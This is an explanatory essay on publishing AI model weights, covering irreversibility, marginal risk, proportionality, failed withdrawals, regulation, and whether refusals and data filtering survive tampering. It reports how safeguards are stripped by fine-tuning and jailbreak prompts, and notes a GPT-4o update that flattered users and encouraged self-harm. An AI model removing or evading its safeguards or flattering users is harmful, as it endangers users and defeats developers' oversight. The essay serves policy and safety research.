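# Releasing Dangerous AI Model Weights and Methods: Reversibility and Proportionality

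## What can be released, and what can be taken back

A developer can release an AI model by hosting it on its own servers and letting people use it over the internet, or by publishing the model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can shut down a hosted model, but it can't withdraw weights that other people have already downloaded, even if it published them too early. If hosting turns out to be too cautious, the developer can still publish the weights later.

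A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. They are stored in a file, and a model is called open-weight if anyone can download that file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, describes open-weight releases as irreversible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) does too, although it sets out the benefits of openness at length and was written by a group that includes staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Both sides of the debate over openness therefore accept that publication is permanent, but they disagree about what follows from it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) places Anthropic and OpenAI on the side of closed frontier models and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face on the side of open ones.

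### The parts of an AI system

A release seldom includes every part of an AI system. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to calling a model simply open or closed. They divide a system into components that their owners can publish or withhold separately.

For someone who wants to use the model, the weights matter most. Anyone who has the weights, the code that runs them (inference code) and enough hardware has the working model. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on new material) at a fraction of the original cost, whether to teach it a neglected language or to remove its safeguards. The hardware can be an obstacle. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, took at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000, not including the servers.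 But small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer, and people who cannot buy processors can often rent them.

Training code shows how the model learned, and lets others repeat or adapt the process if they have their own data and computing power. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the training data to trace a model's biases to their source, or to check whether the data included questions from a test on which the model scored well. The weights alone are not enough for either task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not count Meta's Llama models as open source because Meta publishes the weights and inference code under a restrictive licence, and does not publish the training code. A dataset can also cause harm on its own. Nobel and colleagues cite an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used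 open dataset.

A method is knowledge of how to do something, such as train a model for a particular ability or strip out its refusals. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) groups technical papers on the training process with training code and configuration settings, as components that help others replicate a model. It rates them a high risk for misuse because people can repurpose them. Someone who has read and understood a method can still use it after the paper is taken down, and can try it on a different model without a copy of the original.

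Developers usually keep other components on their own servers, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every user's request), the filters that screen requests and answers, and the usage logs. Anthropic and xAI publish their system prompts, but anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the prompt and the filters. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the risks and benefits depend on the specific combination of components that a developer makes public, so it is hard to judge the danger from the phrase "releasing a model" alone.

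### From private use to open weights

Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides that gradient into finer steps. The table uses the report's steps, takes most of its examples from the report, and adds what the developer can still do at each step. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to the model.

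| Form of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private use | Nothing directly | Change or delete the model | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access through an app | Send requests and read the answers | Monitor use, set limits, block users, repair or retire the model | Midjourney v7 |
| Hosted access through an API | Build the model into other products | The same | Claude 4 |
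| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model without holding its weights | The same, and withdraw the adapted version | GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Run, alter and pass on copies | Stop its own downloads, offer a newer version | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Open weights, code and data | Also study and repeat the training | The same | BLOOM, GPT-J |

A developer can take back access to hosted fine-tuning, but not weights it has released. Hosted access can still be abused. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. But the host can detect such an attack and cut off the attacker, and it can do neither once the attacker has the weights.

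Vetted access, which is limited to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked, does not have its own row because a developer can vet people before giving them either access to a hosted model or the weights themselves. The developer can revoke access to a hosted model, but once it sends out the weights, it has to trust recipients not to share them. Solaiman considers this kind of vetting a barrier, but an unreliable one, because the developer cannot fully monitor whether a recipient passes the file to a colleague. Meta restricted who could obtain its LLaMA 1 model, but the weights still leaked online in March 2023. Licences have a similar weakness because developers find their terms hard to enforce and malicious users can easily ignore them.

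Staged release widens access in steps, with time between them for testing, but the developer controls only the steps not yet taken. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms as it went. At each stage it could have withheld the next larger size, but it could not have recalled the one already published. In 2022 Stability AI opened hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

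Even private use carries some risk of this kind, because someone could steal what a developer has not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Three senses of reversibility

Reversibility is a matter of degree. People who call a release reversible or irreversible may be referring to whether the developer can end access, whether anyone can remove the copies, or whether anyone can repair the harm.

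A model's host can end a user's access at any time and send a fix to every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install an update. Once weights are published, access can be reduced but is hard to end completely. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse but not to a determined person, who can look for a copy elsewhere. NTIA, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, observed in its 2024 report on open-weight models that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and that this affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work; these tools cannot reach a small model on a laptop.

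Users of a hosted model don't receive a copy of it, so there is nothing to take back. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that once weights are published, the developer and the platforms can stop further downloads from their own sites, but they cannot revoke copies people already have, and users can keep sharing those copies directly with one another.

Whether harm can be repaired depends much more on the type of harm than on the form of release. If a fraudster uses a hosted model to write scam letters, the host can close the account and a bank can refund the victims. If a user obtains working instructions for a weapon, closing the account the next day ends that user's access to the model, but the user still has the instructions. Hosting therefore makes access reversible, but not the consequences of use. Conversely, the release of a weak open-weight model may be permanent and yet cause only damage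 that people can repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes recovery measures that restore normal functioning after a shock, but finds little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI.

A measure therefore counts as reversible if the developer or authority can later change it and end most, but not necessarily all, of its effects. Hosted access usually meets that standard, but publishing weights does not.

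### Marginal risk

The objection to publishing something depends on how much danger publication adds, which is usually called marginal risk. Permanence alone does not make a release wrong, since a published chemistry textbook is permanent too.

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. NTIA extended the idea to benefits and set three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones; it must be greater than the risk from other technologies, including smaller AI models; and it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. The last condition follows from irreversibility, since restricting new releases does not affect old ones.

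How dangerous a release looks depends on the models it is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other open-weight models of the time, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well. On this measure, the release therefore added little to what people could already download, though the score would look alarming if there were no other open models.

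The concept has limits that matter more for a permanent act than for a temporary one. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. A series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can also raise the total substantially. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that a baseline comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards further. A host can repeat the comparison every month and act on the result, but a developer that has already published can do very little about what it finds.

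### Proportionality

Once we know the added risk, we still have to decide whether a release is worth it. Proportionality, a legal test for drastic measures, offers a way to work through that decision. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) traces the test from German law to courts across Europe, Canada, South Africa and Israel, with the United States a partial exception. The full test has four steps.

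- **Legitimate aim.** The measure must serve a proper purpose: a developer that publishes weights so that hospitals can run a model without sending patient records to another company has one.
- **Suitability.** The measure must actually help to achieve the purpose: publishing weights alone is a poor way to let researchers trace a model's biases to its training data, because the data stay private.
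- **Necessity.** No milder measure would do the job: if the purpose is an independent safety audit, vetted access for the auditors may be enough, and publication then goes further than it needs to.
- **Balance.** The gain must outweigh the cost: even where only publication would let speakers of a small language adapt a model freely, that benefit has to exceed the marginal risk of giving attackers the same file.

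Reversible alternatives matter at the necessity step of the proportionality test. In *Bank Mellat*, a 2013 case about British sanctions on an Iranian bank, Lord Reed defined this step as whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". The step is easy to overuse because, as UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains, he also warned that a judge can nearly always think of something a little milder. A milder measure may not be a real alternative, as with hosted access for a clinic that wants the weights only to keep data on its own premises. Judges can also apply the same test and reach different results, as they did in *Bank Mellat* despite agreeing on the four steps.

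Toh and Jain use "proportionate" more narrowly, to mean that access should become more restricted and conditional as a model's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. This is a sensible default, but it gives less guidance on whether a particular release serves its purpose, or whether something short of publication would.

### Voluntary and forced publication

In law, proportionality governs how public authorities may interfere with people's rights, as the judgment in *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* restates. A developer that chooses to publish its own model doesn't infringe its own rights, so for voluntary publication the four steps are a borrowed way of reasoning about what the developer owes to everyone else. They can be legally binding when a government bans a release or a court orders one.

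Forced publication would be a remedy, meaning something a court or authority orders to correct a wrong. Other remedies include payment, deletion, licensing and more limited disclosure, but forced publication makes a developer release weights, algorithms or methods to everyone against its will. A court could plausibly be asked to order it. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly breaking a promise to put the public before profit, he demanded, according to Nobel and colleagues, that the company return to its open source roots. Because forced publication takes a valuable asset from a developer that has not agreed to give it up, the court must ask whether payment, a licence or supervised disclosure would correct the wrong just as well. Publication also exposes people who had no part in the dispute to whatever the published copies make possible. If a higher court later finds the order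 mistaken, it can overturn the judgment but cannot retrieve the files.

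## Why published weights cannot be withdrawn

A developer that regrets publishing a model can delete the file from its own page within minutes, but the effect depends on whether other people copied the file while it was up. In the best-documented attempts to withdraw a model, copies remained after the deletion.

### From one upload to many copies

A copy of a weights file works without any contact with the developer, who often doesn't know who has it. For example, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out under the MIT License, a standard permissive software licence. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack* explains that the licence sets no usage caps and requires no registration.

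Some people who download the file keep it to themselves. Others upload public copies, known as mirrors, to a platform or through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file to one another without a central server. Many people also change the file before they share it. They may fine-tune it for a new task, or quantise it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A platform that searches for exact copies of the original will miss these changed files.

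Jordamøn (2026) reports in *The open-source runway* that by January 2026 users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face more than a billion times, and developers had built 113,000 variations on them. The download count overstates how many people hold a copy, because one person or automated system can download the same file repeatedly. The variations are better evidence of spread, since they would stay online if Alibaba deleted its originals.

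Once someone has downloaded a complete copy of a model, the developer cannot take it back by deleting the original. Once someone puts up a mirror, newcomers can still get the model too, and the deletion only makes them search a little longer. Both can happen within hours for a popular model. Deletion works if nobody has downloaded the file yet, and a developer that quickly pulls an obscure model may well succeed. Journalists are unlikely to report such a case, so the known attempts probably make withdrawal look somewhat harder than it is.

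### Attempts to take models back

Meta began offering LLaMA on 24 February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan, according to the article *Runaway LLaMA*. CyberScoop soon found the model available through various torrents. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reproduces a 4 March post from a user already running the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a top gaming card of the time had.

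In response, a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice on 20 March against llama-dl, a repository that it accused of hosting the model or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 linked repositories, but the takedown did not affect the torrents or copies that people had already saved. On 6 June two US senators, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive asking how the company was changing its practices given the model's "unrestrained availability".

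In April 2024, Microsoft researchers deleted WizardLM-2 a few hours after releasing it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a commercial host, described the withdrawal in a blog post, *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, and still invited readers to try the model on its own service, where it ran under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". Microsoft had not found the model to be dangerous, so the case is evidence of how fast copies spread but little evidence about harm.

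According to its project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft published the text-to-speech model VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. The model could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. Microsoft removed the code on 5 September after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". The withdrawal was only partial, since the page still links to the weights of a smaller version.

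Other people soon shared copies. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror page, offers the models with the missing code, which the studio restored from a community copy. By June 2026, *VibeVoice CoreAI* offered a compressed version of the larger model for Apple computers. Microsoft had no obvious copyright complaint because it had released VibeVoice under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy and share it. Meta, by contrast, could call copies of LLaMA infringing because LLaMA's licence restricted copying.

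Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in 2026 Hugging Face took down a model that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks. In July the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, and many more remained in November. Alibaba now keeps its most capable new models on its own servers, which limits what people can download in future, but the older Qwen weights are still in circulation.

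### What platforms and governments can still do

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass. Platforms and governments can still make published weights harder to find or riskier to misuse, but each tool affects only some of the people who have a copy.

**Removal by platforms** mainly stops casual users. It does not reach torrents, private copies or platforms that refuse to cooperate. GitHub could remove 403 repositories together because its records linked them to llama-dl, but an independent upload under a new name has no such link. Removing an app does even less. South Korea temporarily pulled the DeepSeek chatbot from its app stores over claims that the company sent user data to China, but this kind of removal does not affect anyone running DeepSeek's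 downloaded weights.

Licence terms can deter companies that put their name on a product and could lose a lawsuit, but anonymous users can ignore them. If the developer chose a permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, there may be no restriction on use to enforce.

**Duties on cloud providers** would reach people who rent computers to run a model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often a better point of control than the models. The argument is strongest for very large models, which few people can run at home. A cloud provider has a customer's payment details and can close the account. But it would need to know which model the customer is running, and file names are unreliable, as OctoAI's relabelled copy of WizardLM-2 shows. Closer inspection would mean looking into customers' private work. The duty would not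 reach people with suitable hardware of their own, or providers in countries that do not impose it.

Such duties are politically contested. Lawfare described a dispute in the United States in September 2026 over whether to hold companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

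**Export controls** let a government require a licence before a company supplies a technology to foreigners. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For a hosted model, the company running it is an obvious chokepoint. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic switched them off worldwide. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* contrasts these two models with the leading Chinese models, which anyone can download and host anywhere.

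An earlier US rule, issued in January 2025, did cover model weights, but only those of certain closed models. It exempted weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration is not enforcing the earlier controls on models, as the former US official Chris McGuire explained in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

China has also been considering controls. In July 2026, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that Chinese regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of model weights abroad. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets a later proposal for new export controls as a signal that Beijing could stop weights from leaving the country, although it is not doing so now. If it did, foreign users might lose access to the next generation of Chinese models, but they would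 keep the weights they already have.

Controls on future releases also have drawbacks. An article in Just Security points out that they would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would push users towards Chinese models. Any US scheme for licensing weights could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into such a scheme anyway.

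Prosecution depends on the police being able to identify and arrest the offender. It usually comes after the harm, and it deters only people who fear being caught. It is therefore useful against many kinds of fraud, but much less useful against someone who plans a mass killing and expects to die in it.

Investigators also have less evidence when a suspect used downloaded weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the systems Claude runs on. When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer has no record of it, so an investigation has to start from something else, such as a suspicious purchase or a victim's complaint.

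### The European Union's recall power

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act says the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks.

A recall is the last stage of a longer process. According to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office can first demand documents and evaluate the model. Before asking for a recall, it can also discuss the problem with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. These powers are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

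The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, full enforcement starts a year later for models on the market before August 2025. That delay covers DeepSeek R1, published in January 2025, and many other models that people have already copied widely.

It is unclear what recalling a model would involve. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the recall of an AI system, but not of a model. Recalling a system means trying to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it after the provider has made it available to deployers. Deployers are people and organisations that use AI under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

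If the Commission read "recall" the same way for models, a provider might comply by deleting its official files, ending its hosted service, asking platforms to remove mirrors and telling business customers to stop using the model. The definition requires measures aimed at recall, whether or not they succeed. It also leaves out people using the system privately at home.

The Commission also addresses its request to the provider, but other people hold the copies. Someone who retrains the model and publishes it under a new name might count as a provider, but the Commission would have to find that person and deal with them separately. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A volunteer who shares a torrent may therefore fall outside the definition.

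Recalling weights that people have already downloaded would mainly affect businesses that want to stay within the law. This could help a lot if the danger came from ordinary commercial use, such as a model giving bad medical advice inside dozens of health apps, because most of those companies would probably replace the model. A recall would do little to reduce the danger from a few malicious people with private copies.

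European law can do more before a model's weights are published than after. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows urgent interim measures when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These include keeping a model off the market when the evidence so far points to a breach of the Act (a prima facie finding). The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

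An order could keep the weights private only if it came before publication, because the first downloads would happen within a day. The Commission would have to learn of the danger before then, and Christoph warns that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small. A developer might also object that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market.

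### Hardware costs, newer models and better defences

Publication is permanent, but the danger from a published model can still change. The cost of hardware keeps some casual misusers from running the largest models, though it does not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group. The developer does not control this cost, which tends to fall as hardware gets cheaper and people make compressed versions of models, as they did with VibeVoice.

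Most users move on from a model when something better appears, and an old model may add little danger once stronger ones are freely available. But people keep using old weights when the newer versions are closed. Jordamøn found that the Qwen image models on Civitai, a commercial creative platform, were community adaptations of older open weights. Someone with a harmful purpose only needs a model that is good enough for the task. A model that can imitate a person's voice well enough to fool a relative today will still be able to do so in ten years.

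Better defences can reduce the danger more directly. If an open-weight model can exploit a flaw in a web browser, that ability becomes useless against users who install an update that fixes the flaw. In a July 2026 letter cited by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open models help defenders find and repair such flaws. There is good reason, then, to expect some cyber risks from an old model to shrink, but the model can still be used against anyone who has not installed the update.

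Other defences improve much more slowly. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models frequently showed more biological expertise than human experts. If a developer published weights with dangerous knowledge of this kind, protection would have to come from measures such as vaccines or stricter checks on orders for genetic material rather than from a software update. Until those measures were in place, the old model would be about as dangerous as on the day of its release. It could even become more dangerous, because the people who hold it can keep training it, strip out its safeguards and connect it to tools that did not exist when its developer tested it.

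## Whether safeguards survive inside published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights must build in any safeguards before release, whether by training the model to refuse certain requests or by keeping certain information out of it. After release, anyone with a copy can try to undo those safeguards by changing the weights.

### Protection around a model and inside it

Many of a hosted model's safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, are not part of the model. The host can also replace a model that behaves badly. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this rollback with the release of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.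 That model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not reverse its release.

Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released filter models for use with their open-weight models. These help a business that wants a safe product, but a malicious user can leave them out. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the open-model developer EleutherAI, argues that suppressing a model's knowledge is a plausible safeguard only when people use the model through interfaces the developer monitors.

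Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them remains in the weights. They can also keep the model from acquiring that knowledge, usually by removing the relevant material from its training data. An attacker only has to change how the model responds to undo a refusal, but needs suitable material to train the model on if the knowledge is missing.

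Tamper resistance is the effort it takes for someone who has a model's weights to remove a safeguard from them. Researchers often measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly.

### How long refusals last

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on tests it had run with the AI safety group Alice on unlocked models, which no longer refuse requests. The Financial Times used free software to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' reprint of the article, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered questions about a poison, which the original had refused to do. An unlocked version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing card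 details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment.

The test is good evidence that removing safeguards now takes little time and skill. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the newspaper reported that the models answered but not whether the answers were correct or went beyond what a library search would find.

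Once someone has unlocked a model, other people can download the result. The software's creator told the Financial Times that users had made more than 3,500 unlocked models with it since its release in 2025, and that people had downloaded them 13 million times. He also said that he had unlocked Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common label for unlocked models. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a 2025 talk by Casper, put the number at about 7,000, but that count used two search terms, so the difference does not measure growth. Many listings are versions of the same model. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report hundreds of unlocked versions of gpt-oss alone. The totals are therefore better evidence of how easy unlocking is than of how many distinct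 dangerous models exist.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested refusals more systematically in *TamperBench*, running nine kinds of attack against 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They used 40 trials to find the most damaging settings for each attack. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell by no more than a tenth, because an attacker gains little from a model that no longer works properly. For every model, at least one attack that met this condition raised the score for harmful requests above 0.74.

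Five of the 21 were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had specially hardened, and they failed too. The scoring is imperfect because a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, but the benchmark tests whether refusals hold, and they clearly did not.

Casper and colleagues found that defences against hostile fine-tuning perform much worse in independent tests than their designers report. Papers that propose a defence often claim that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when independent teams attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Petropoulos and colleagues accept both criticisms but think it is far too early to dismiss the whole approach, and call for more investment in it.

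Hosted models have weak refusals as well. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers behind TamperBench, says in University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the weaknesses found in open models may not be unique to them, and that open models remain essential to research. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) reports a pilot study in which almost a third of AI models' answers gave meaningful help to someone posing as a terrorist, even with guardrails in place.

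A company that hosts a model can fix a failed safeguard for every user at once. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi 2.6 past its restrictions through prompts alone, then alerted Moonshot. Moonshot had not replied, but even if it had issued a corrected model, people could have gone on using the old one. Hadley concludes in CTC Sentinel that people can probably remove the guardrails of every open-weight model, and that a release could therefore be "catastrophically irreversible". The evidence supports the claim about guardrails, but whether removing them would be catastrophic depends on what information the model contains.

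### Keeping the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that had never learned a dangerous subject would be harder to misuse. The study, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first appeared in August 2025. Its two lead authors also led the review of open problems, so the review's favourable view of filtering is not an independent endorsement.

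The team used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. Experts had designed this public multiple-choice test to cover biology that is closely related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The team wanted a model that did badly on this test and normally on everything else.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of technical terms, and the more than 90% of documents that contained too few of them went straight into the training data. In the second, a small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, classified each remaining document as one to keep or remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

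The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the team skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document the list had flagged, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. For a third, the team used the same strict filter in the main part but both stages in the final part, which removed 4.96% of the documents there.

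The unfiltered model got about half of the WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing. When the team removed the answer options, so that a model could not pick the one that looked most likely, the filtered models did no better than chance. With the options included, they did somewhat better but still worse than the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and language. The effect within biology is harder to judge. Casper and colleagues point out that the filter removed many harmless documents along with the suspect ones, and a vaccine researcher would probably want a model trained on some of that material.

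Next, the team tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best protections that developers add after training. One of those protections, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless text unrelated to biology, whereas the filtered models were unaffected.

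Filtering did not help when someone supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. This matters because people increasingly connect models to search tools that can find such passages. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but all the defences failed when the team combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

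O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about the headline number. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost, and Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of this length might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers may instead be limited by a shortage of good training text. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble, but they do not know how much such material an attacker would need.

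The study was also small by current standards. It covered one size of text-only model, which the team had not trained to follow instructions, and measured knowledge with test questions instead of practical tasks.

### Where filtering works less well

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They argue that a scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, while a model can write abuse or agree to a harmful request without any special knowledge. If this is right, filtering could make a model less useful for advice on pathogens but would do little to prevent its use for harassment.

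Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a related objection in the Financial Times article. He said a model that has not been trained on dangerous material may be "naive" and fail to detect malicious use. This is a drawback for a hosted model that is supposed to refuse malicious users, but it matters less once the weights are public, because an attacker can remove the refusals anyway.

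The results also depend on how the data is filtered. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite the company's tests as evidence that this filtering was ineffective. It is difficult to compare with the successful experiments because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed.

Casper and colleagues cite work by Wei and others (2025) as a sign that filtering niche scientific subjects out of training data does not give durable protection. This is a warning for biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers may leave out viral sequences, but that removes only one branch of biology, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed a broad field from a language model's training data. Viral genes also follow the same genetic code as the genes of the cells they infect, so a biological model might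 need little new data to fill the gap. Experiments on language models cannot rule this out.

Cybersecurity poses a different problem because defenders looking for software flaws need much the same knowledge as attackers. A filter that removed what attackers need would probably also remove what defenders need. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Removable modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including people with a good reason to use it. A developer could train one model for the public and another for vetted users, but training a large model twice is very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both from a single training run. They did the work at AE Studio, a technology company, in collaboration with Anthropic.

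Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology modules always learn from the text, but the shared weights learn from it only some of the time (about half in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the modules, which the developer can delete.

The team expressed performance as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training run needed to match the tested model at predicting virology text. The ordinary model is trained on all the data. A model with a ratio of 0.5 predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its run, and a model with a ratio of 1 does as well as the ordinary model did at the end. Even a model trained without any virology text scores well above zero, because general knowledge of language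 helps to predict any text.

In a trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. On one topic it was meant to lose, it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering. The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting modules again worked about as well as filtering, and needed one training run instead of five. The team also tried unlearning, an attempt to erase knowledge from a finished model. It seemed to work, but fine-tuning the model brought most of the knowledge back.

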